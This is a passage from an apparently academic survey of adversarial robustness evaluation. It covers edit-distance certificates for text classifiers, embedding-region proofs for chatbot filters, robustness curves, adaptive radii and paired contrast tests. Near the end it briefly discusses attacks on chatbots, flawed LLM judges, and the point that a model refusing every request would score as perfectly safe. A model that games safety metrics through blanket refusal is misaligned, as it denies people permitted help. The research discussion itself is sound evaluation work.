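for whichever other class gives the smallest result. With a margin of 4 and a G of 1.5, the radius is 2.

The hard part is to find G. The network turns letters into vectors, and each later layer turns one sequence of vectors into another. Levenshtein distance compares symbols, which are either the same or different, so it cannot measure how far apart two such sequences are. The ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty) can. It uses the same three operations as Levenshtein distance but gives them different costs:

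- deleting or inserting a vector costs its length;
- matching vector a with vector b costs ‖a − b‖.

The ERP distance is the smallest total change needed to turn one sequence into the other. With ordinary numbers in place of vectors, the sequences (2, 5, 1) and (2, 4) are 2 apart, because matching 5 with 4 adds 1 and deleting the final 1 adds another 1. If each letter is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the L∞ norm measures vector length, every edit adds 1 and the ERP distance equals Levenshtein distance.

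Each layer can stretch this distance by at most a certain factor. For the first layer, which replaces letters with embeddings, the factor is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. In the convolutional layers that follow, each output depends on a short window of neighbouring positions. A changed vector affects every window that contains it, so the factor is the sum of the strengths of the weights across the window. The last factor is the distance between the weights of the two classes. Multiplying all the factors gives G.

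Ordinary training makes G far too large. On short film reviews from SST-2, it produced a classifier with 89.0 per cent accuracy and no certified answers. LipsLev therefore divides each layer by its factor during training, which keeps G at or below 1 but makes the classifier much less accurate. The table compares the share of correct answers that LipsLev certified with the share that stayed correct under every possible single edit, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues found by trying them all.

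| Data set | Accuracy | Withstood every single edit | Proved at distance 1 | Proved at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

On AG's News, the proof failed to certify more than a third of the answers that no single edit could change. But it took about 0.01 seconds per item, while trying every edit took 29 seconds, about 3,000 times as long. For two other versions of the classifier, the ratio was above 10,000, consistent with the four orders of magnitude in the paper's summary. Trying every pair of edits was too slow to finish.

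Another experiment on SST-2 shows why ranking classifiers by verified accuracy is risky. Abad Rocamora and colleagues penalised large values of G during training instead of fixing it. The strongest penalty produced a classifier that gave nearly every review the same answer, like the program in the earlier three-box example that rejects every application. Its accuracy was only 56.2 per cent, but its verified accuracy was 55.7 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent for the corresponding LipsLev classifier.

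LipsLev works only for convolutional networks. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no finite G in their usual form. They also read text as tokens, so changing one character can change how a whole word is divided.

### What a radius of 1 or 2 is worth

| | Edits covered | Certainty | Cost per text | Typical reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | replacements from a list | certain | one pass for synonyms | any combination of listed synonyms |
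| CERT-ED | inserting, deleting or substituting words | 95% confidence | 5,000 passes | 2 to 8 words |
| LipsLev | inserting, deleting or substituting characters | certain | one pass | 1 or 2 characters, for some texts |

The radii in the last column are in different units, and a radius of 2 characters is a much weaker guarantee than a radius of 2 words. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies language models, counts only substituted words, so its guarantee doesn't cover a text with even one inserted word.

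One or two character edits hardly ever change the topic of a news story, so nearly all the answers that a certificate guarantees won't change within that radius are correct. But a radius of 2 characters would not cover the typical result of Charmer, DeepWordBug or TextFooler on AG's News. A radius of 2 words is more useful because it covers any misspelling of those words.

For sentiment, the value of a guarantee depends on how long and how mixed the review is. Changing two words seldom reverses a long and wholly negative review. But it did reverse one of the edited IMDB reviews from the previous section, so a classifier with a radius of 2 words at that review must be wrong about one of the two versions. In a single sentence, even one character can matter. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that short texts were also harder to certify. On SST-2, certified texts averaged 127 characters and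 the rest averaged 98.

For entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), a radius of one word is usually harmful. Replacing "men" with "women" or "sitting" with "standing" can change the correct answer, and most sentences contain several such words. Suppose replacing one word can change the correct label of 90 per cent of pairs, and a classifier has a certified accuracy of 60 per cent at radius 1. By the formula s + p − 1, where p is now the share of pairs whose label can change, the classifier must be wrong about a neighbour of at least half the pairs. A certificate for a list of checked synonyms makes more sense here, although Casadio and colleagues point out that even replacing "good" with "best" can affect entailment.

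### Certifying regions of meaning

Another option is to certify a region around a sentence's embedding, in the hope that it contains sentences with the same meaning. Casadio and colleagues studied this for two filters a chatbot might need. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. A fixed encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network classifies the vector. A verification program then tries to prove that the network gives the same answer throughout a region.

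Most vectors in such a region correspond to no sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They also use the term when an encoder places sentences with different meanings close together. They measured how much a proof covers by generating altered versions of the original sentences, 144,500 for the robot task and 11,209 for the medical one, and counting how many fell inside the regions. Each cell in the table gives the figure for robot questions first and medical questions second.

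| Region around each sentence | Regions proved | Altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|
| Cube reaching 0.005 in each direction | 88.67% / 97.86% | 1.95% / 0.09% |
| Cube reaching 0.05 in each direction | 0.00% / 5.00% | 38.47% / 28.49% |
| Box around the sentence and some altered versions | 1.80% / 50.09% | 47.67% / 28.74% |

The strong proof results for the small cubes cover very few sentences, since only ten of the 11,209 altered medical questions fell inside one. The boxes in the last row, whose shape depends on how real sentences vary, did at least as well as the larger cubes on both measures. Training the network on the worst points inside such boxes, and using a more precise verification program, raised the share of proved boxes to 45.12 per cent for robot questions and 82.24 per cent for medical ones. The test favours the boxes somewhat, because the same kinds of edit produced both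 the boxes and the sentences used to test them.

The value of a box depends on the sentences that define it. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a message in which the user says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?". One result asked whether the listener takes pleasure in conversation, which is no longer a question about robots. Two people checked 290 altered sentences. For the robot questions rephrased by a language model, one judged that the original label was still correct in 78 per cent of cases and the other in 70 per cent, and they often disagreed about which ones. Both judged that one rephrased question was close in meaning to the original but had a different label. It asked whether feelings make "it" a machine or a person, where the original had asked about "you".

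Casadio and colleagues therefore propose reporting an embedding error alongside every such proof, which is the share of regions that contain at least one known sentence from another class. If a region contains such a sentence, a valid proof for that region guarantees that the network misclassifies the sentence. They limit the harm from such errors by certifying only the class for which a missed case would be dangerous. A harmless remark in a region certified as medical makes the chatbot decline to answer something it could have answered, whereas a medical question in a region certified as harmless would be guaranteed to pass the filter.

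Certificates for embeddings also don't translate easily into edit distances. Text-CRS, a method from 2024, certifies robustness to changes in word embeddings and word order. Huang and colleagues calculated that its guarantee corresponds to an edit distance of zero for any text longer than two words.

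## Alternatives to a fixed threshold

Attack success rates and certified accuracy both depend on a fixed distance. Several proposals avoid using the same distance for every input by measuring how the output responds, reporting results at all thresholds, setting a radius for each input, or using labels in place of distances. Proposals that rely less on distance require more knowledge of the correct answers.

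### Dividing the change in output by the change in input

Henderson and colleagues define the adversarial gain of a changed input x' as

β = D_out(f(x), f(x')) / D_in(x, x'),

where D_in measures how far the input moved and D_out how far the model's output moved. Either distance may compare embeddings. The idea comes from control theory, where a stable system reacts only slightly to a slight disturbance. An attacker may rewrite a whole text, but a large change in the output is then no surprise.

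Gain also works for models that write text, where it can be unclear what counts as a mistake. An earlier attack on a translation program changed "A toddler is cooking with another person" into a garbled sentence about a dog. The attack was counted as a success when the German words for "dog" and "sits" appeared in the output, but Henderson and colleagues point out that the program had translated the altered sentence correctly.

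The gain between random pairs of real texts is the baseline for judging whether a gain is high. The embeddings in the table come from the sentence encoder InferSent.

| Task | Input distance | Output distance | Real pairs | Attacked texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | words added or changed | 1 if the label changes, otherwise 0 | 0.018 | 0.241 |
| Sentiment | cosine distance of embeddings | 1 if the label changes, otherwise 0 | 1.18 | 22.6 |
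| Summaries | cosine distance of embeddings | cosine distance of embeddings | 2.174 | 134.62 |

Attacked texts have 13 times the gain of real pairs in the first row and 62 times in the last, but some of the highest gains come from input distances close to zero. In one news item, the attack replaced "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel". InferSent measured a distance of 0.00 between the two versions, while the summary moved by 0.46. Henderson and colleagues add 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which gives this item a gain of 4,694. Adding 0.001 instead would give about a tenth of that. In the second row, the confidence interval for attacked texts runs from −3.96 to 42.5. A gain can't be negative, so a few extreme values probably dominate the average.

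Counting words avoids this problem, because the smallest edit has size 1. But a one-word edit that flips the label then always has a gain of 1, more than 50 times the typical 0.018, even if the new label is correct. When "We are now hiring" becomes "We are not hiring", a program that correctly changes its answer has a gain of 1, while one that wrongly keeps its answer has a gain of 0. The typical gain is so low because two unrelated reviews differ in most of their words. Pairs of real texts that differ in one word and have different labels would make a fairer baseline, but they are rare unless people write them.

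Henderson and colleagues accept that a high gain does not prove that the classifier made a mistake. Their measure works best when the embedding reflects the change in meaning. In one example, an attack added the words "cram cheesy" to a review that ranked a film among an actor's best screen work, and the classifier changed its answer. The embedding moved by 0.22, and the gain, calculated here from the classifier's probabilities, was 1.34. That is not far above the 0.85 for real pairs, so the new answer may well have been right.

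### Accuracy at every threshold

A robustness curve plots a classifier's robust accuracy, or its error, against the threshold. Suppose the fewest edits needed to make a classifier get each of five texts wrong are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 5, where the 0 is for a text it already gets wrong. Its accuracy is 80 per cent with no edits, 60 per cent with up to one, 20 per cent with up to two, and zero with up to five.

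In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) looked at 22 papers from three leading conferences. Twelve gave results for a single threshold, five for a few, and only five examined thresholds extensively. To find out whether the number of thresholds matters, Risse and colleagues compared published models trained in different ways on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of images for which an attack within the L∞ threshold found an error.

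| Threshold | Adversarial training | Robust-loss training | Margin and adversarial training | Margin training for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest threshold and last at the largest. Reporting results at a second or third threshold would not settle the ranking. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two sets of thresholds with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every threshold in the first set and the other does better at every threshold in the second.

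The curve can also suggest that a model was fitted to its test. Two models trained to resist L∞ changes of 0.1 have curves that bend near 0.1. Training may have moved their errors just beyond that threshold without making the models much more robust in general.

Most attacks look for any error within a given threshold, so drawing a curve across thresholds means running them again for each one. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and its results for all the test inputs give the whole curve. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines several such attacks and keeps the smallest successful change to each image. The true minimum may be smaller still, so further searching can only lower the curve. The paper's attacks all follow gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients may look better than it is.

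Scionis and colleagues also ranked 30 models at a range of thresholds with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Under the L2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the threshold changed. To get a single ranking, they divide the area under each model's curve by the area under an ideal curve, which uses the most robust model for each image. The score needs no threshold, but it still depends on the norm and the other models in the comparison. The model with the highest L∞ score, 87.7 out of 100, scored only 25.5 under the L1 norm.

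The area under the whole curve includes accuracy too low to be useful. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, count only the part of the curve where accuracy is at least some minimum τ. Their example is a program that sorts mail and costs more than it saves once its error rate exceeds 5 per cent. On CIFAR-10 with a τ of 70 per cent, a model trained against L2 changes of 0.5 scored higher than models trained against larger changes, whose advantage lay mostly below the minimum. A user can often justify τ by the consequences of errors, which is harder to do for ε. The suggested defaults for τ are less convincing, because they fall from 75 per cent for two classes to 1.7 per cent for a thousand, which few users would find acceptable.

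None of these curves takes account of changes in the true label. The office form with three boxes, which the office approves only if all three are ticked, makes the difficulty plain:

| Boxes an attacker may change | Program that follows the rule | Program that rejects everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 87.5% |
| up to 1 | 50% | 87.5% |
| up to 2 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| up to 3 | 0% | 87.5% |

The useless program scores higher at every threshold except 0 and has a much larger area under its curve. The perfect rule's curve would serve as a ceiling, but drawing it requires knowing the label-changing distance ε*(x) of every input.

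Sampling real inputs gives only a loose upper bound on a model's robustness. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that robustness within a radius is at most 1 minus the probability that two random inputs lie within that radius of each other and get different outputs. For the perfect rule and a radius of one box, this probability is 6/64, so the bound is about 91 per cent, but the rule's actual robustness is 50 per cent. The gap is large because two random forms are seldom neighbours, whereas an attacker always starts next to the original.

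### A radius for each input

If inputs differ in how far they are from another class, the threshold can differ too. Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue for such an adaptive radius. An earlier version of their paper, *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, sets it to

r(x) = c × (distance from x to the nearest example with a different label).

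If c is at most 1/2, the areas around examples from different classes never overlap, so the requirements on the classifier can't contradict each other.

Their illustration has four points on a plane. On the left, a class 0 point at height 0.9 lies just below a class 1 point at height 1.1. On the right, the class 0 point is again at height 0.9, but the class 1 point is at height 2. A single radius for all four points can be at most 0.1, because the two points on the left are only 0.2 apart. A horizontal boundary at height 1 stays at least 0.1 from every point, but on the right it passes needlessly close to the lower point. With c = 1/2, the radius stays at 0.1 on the left and becomes 0.55 on the right, so the boundary has to rise between the two points there.

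Robi Bhattacharjee and Kamalika Chaudhuri go further in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* by replacing the ball with a region that can have any shape. The region around x contains every input that is closer to x than to any naturally occurring input of another class. If x is at 0 on a line and the only input of another class is at 4, the region contains every point below 2, with no lower limit. A ball around x that stops at 2 would also have to stop at −2.

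The matching classifier is the nearest-class classifier from Yang and colleagues' proof. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that it is as accurate as any classifier can be and gives the same label throughout every such region, and that no equally accurate classifier can have larger regions around all inputs at once. With enough data, a vote among the nearest labelled examples approaches this classifier if the number of voting examples grows faster than the logarithm of the total number of examples.

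These results remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy on naturally occurring inputs, but they assume that we know where each class occurs. In practice, the radius has to come from a data set, and the nearest collected example of another class is usually much farther away than the nearest possible one. The 7 and the 9 in Goodfellow's example are 0.996 apart in the L∞ norm. If that 9 were the nearest digit of another class, the 7 would get a radius of half that distance, or 0.498. In the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, a person using an image editor could change the label of 88 per cent of digits by moving them no more than 0.4, so a radius of 0.498 would be too large for most of them.

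An adaptive radius gives each input its own threshold, such as half the distance to the nearest example in the data with a different label. Suppose that the nearest such example to the notice "We are now hiring" is 20 character edits away. The radius is then 10 edits, which includes "We are not hiring" even though its meaning is the opposite. Adding that sentence to the data reduces the radius to half an edit, which excludes even a one-character typo. An adaptive radius can therefore handle inputs that need different thresholds, but it can't separate harmless changes from harmful ones at the same distance.

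The amount of data needed is another obstacle. Chowdhury and Urner prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier remains accurate when they add training points inside each example's radius. But the number of examples their proof requires grows at least exponentially with the number of dimensions, and even a small digit image has 784 dimensions.

Some training methods set the radius using a quantity that is easier to obtain than the distance at which the true label changes. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) uses the model's margin, which is the probability it gives to the correct class minus the highest probability it gives to any other. The margin measures how strongly the model favours the correct class, not how far the input can change before its true label does. For example, a model that hasn't learned the effect of "not" can have a large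 margin on "We are now hiring" and still misclassify "We are not hiring", which differs by one letter.

### Listing changes and testing pairs

An evaluator can also list the changes that a model must withstand, such as doubled letters or particular synonyms, instead of measuring distance. A list can allow "hiring" to become "recruiting" and exclude the change from "now" to "not". No threshold on edit distance can do both, because the first change takes more edits than the second. Like a threshold, the list has to suit the task.

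Checking the altered sentences by hand adds some protection. *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets* (2024) describes a test in which a program replaced verbs, adjectives and adverbs in SNLI sentences with WordNet synonyms. The researchers then reviewed the new sentences for grammar and coherence. The accuracy of ELECTRA-small, a small language model, fell from 89.9 per cent on the standard test to 72.5 per cent on the altered one. Training on similar changes raised accuracy on the altered test to 85.5 per cent. Part of the fall may come from changed labels, since a synonym with the wrong sense can change the correct label and still leave the sentence grammatical and coherent.

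A model that never changes its answer passes any test made up only of harmless changes. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* traces the conflict between robustness and accuracy to the demand for a constant output near each input. It proposes "local equivariance" instead, so that the model's output should change as the correct output does. Paired tests apply the same principle to individual examples by including some edits that must alter the answer and others that must not. For the question of whether a firm is hiring, a small test could look like this:

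| Program | Keeps "yes" for "We are noow hiring" and "We are recruiting" | Switches to "no" for "We are not hiring" and "We are now firing" |
|---|---|---|
| always answers "yes" | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| answers "yes" only to texts containing "now hiring" | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| understands the notices | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Either column alone would give one of the bad programs full marks.

The contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, described earlier, consist mostly of edits that alter the answer. Their consistency score counts a set as passed only if the model is right about every text in it. For single pairs, the version that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use in their study of edits by language models amounts to

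consistency = 100 × (pairs with both answers right) / (all pairs).

On pairs made by unticking one box of a complete form, the program that rejects every form scores 0 and the program that follows the rule scores 100.

Consistency also depends on accuracy on individual texts. If a model gets 40 of the 200 texts in 100 pairs wrong, its consistency is 60 per cent if each error falls in a different pair, but 80 per cent if they fall two to a pair. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) therefore measures how often an equally accurate model would be less consistent. On one of Gardner and colleagues' sets, about when and how often events happen, a model had a consistency of only 8.0 per cent but was more consistent than an equally accurate model in 95.2 per cent of cases. Its low score came from low accuracy, not from an unusual tendency to treat edited texts like the originals.

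People have to write most of these tests. Programs can produce many of the harmless edits, but making an edit that reliably changes the answer usually requires a model that can already do the task. Gardner and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,000 edited examples take about a person-week, though this varies greatly between tasks. They recommend that a data set's creators write the tests before releasing it, starting from a list of the abilities it should test. *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) notes that whoever edits a factual question must also make sure that the new question is factually sound.

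A model that fails a paired test has made a real error, but passing proves little, because nobody can label every text near the original. Gardner and colleagues call this "solely negative predictive power". The score also measures performance on typical small edits, not the worst ones. Contrastive training uses the same two kinds of edit and also depends on correctly labelled pairs.

### Judging each input by its own label

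The most direct way to avoid a bad distance is to return to the broad definition, which counts any input the model gets wrong. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest based on this definition. Defenders submit a model that labels pictures as a bird or a bicycle, and attackers, who have full access to the model, may submit any picture. An attack succeeds if the model confidently gives one label and every human judge agrees that the picture is unambiguously the other.

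The model may abstain when it is unsure, but it must answer correctly on at least 80 per cent of a private set of ordinary pictures, so it cannot always abstain. A single confident mistake breaks a defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days wins the main prize. People have to look at every attack, so each team may submit only ten a day.

These rules deal with both kinds of adversarial example. A picture altered until it shows a bicycle has the true label "bicycle", so a model that still answers "bird" is wrong, however small the alteration. But the result doesn't include a radius within which the model is robust, or a proof of robustness. A model that withstands attacks for 90 days may fail the next day. The question of birds and bicycles was also chosen because people can answer it reliably, whereas judges might never agree on how to label a lukewarm film review.

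Attack programs also can no longer copy the label from the original picture. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) counts any recognisable picture that the classifier gets wrong as adversarial, even an unrealistic one, and uses an image generator to produce pictures of a presumed class. The presumed class needs checking, because people often disagree about what generated pictures show. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), five crowd workers labelled each generated picture, and all five agreed on only about half of them, depending on the data set, so a rule requiring unanimity would discard the rest.

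For attacks on language models, there is often no original input to measure from. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) contrast these attacks with attacks on image classifiers in *Position*, a paper about the difficulty of research on attacking language models. With an image classifier, the right answer depends on the input, so replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack, and a limit on the norm of the change roughly guarantees that the cat is still there. With a chatbot, the developer wants certain harmful outputs never to occur, whatever the user types. Whether an attack succeeds therefore depends on the output, not on the prompt's distance from some other prompt.

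Dropping the distance creates other difficulties. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and a model that repeats a harmful text at a user's request may produce a harmful output without revealing a new weakness. Attacks and defences are also hard to compare without agreed limits on attackers. A model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score, just as a model that always abstained would win the bird contest without the 80 per cent rule. A chatbot has no single task on which to set such a minimum, so evaluators need a broader test of its usefulness.

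Early studies of language models judged outputs by human labels or simple phrase matching, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Evaluators now usually ask another language model to judge them. Rando and colleagues warn that many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can also score almost perfectly while missing the same cases as the judge.

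Human ratings are affordable for evaluating finished attacks. For *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people on whether pictures looked modified. They suggest 18-minute sessions paid at £9 an hour, or £2.70 per session. At that rate, 346 sessions would cost about £930 before fees, or less than 3 pence per rating. They set no limit on pixel changes, but they do apply a threshold to the ratings. Altered pictures count as imperceptible only if their average rating is within 0.2 of the average for real ones. None of the six attacks they tested met this standard.

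At the same price, human ratings are far too expensive to use during an attack's search. The most thorough version of the search by Scionis and colleagues makes 12,000 passes through the model per image, or roughly 6,000 altered versions. One human rating for each version would cost about £165 per image. Attack programs therefore still need a cheap filter, whether a distance or a model, and people can check only the final images. Fazlija and colleagues tried GPT-4o as a first screen for modified pictures. It consistently flagged the results of four attacks but not those of the other two, although people could tell that all six had altered the pictures.
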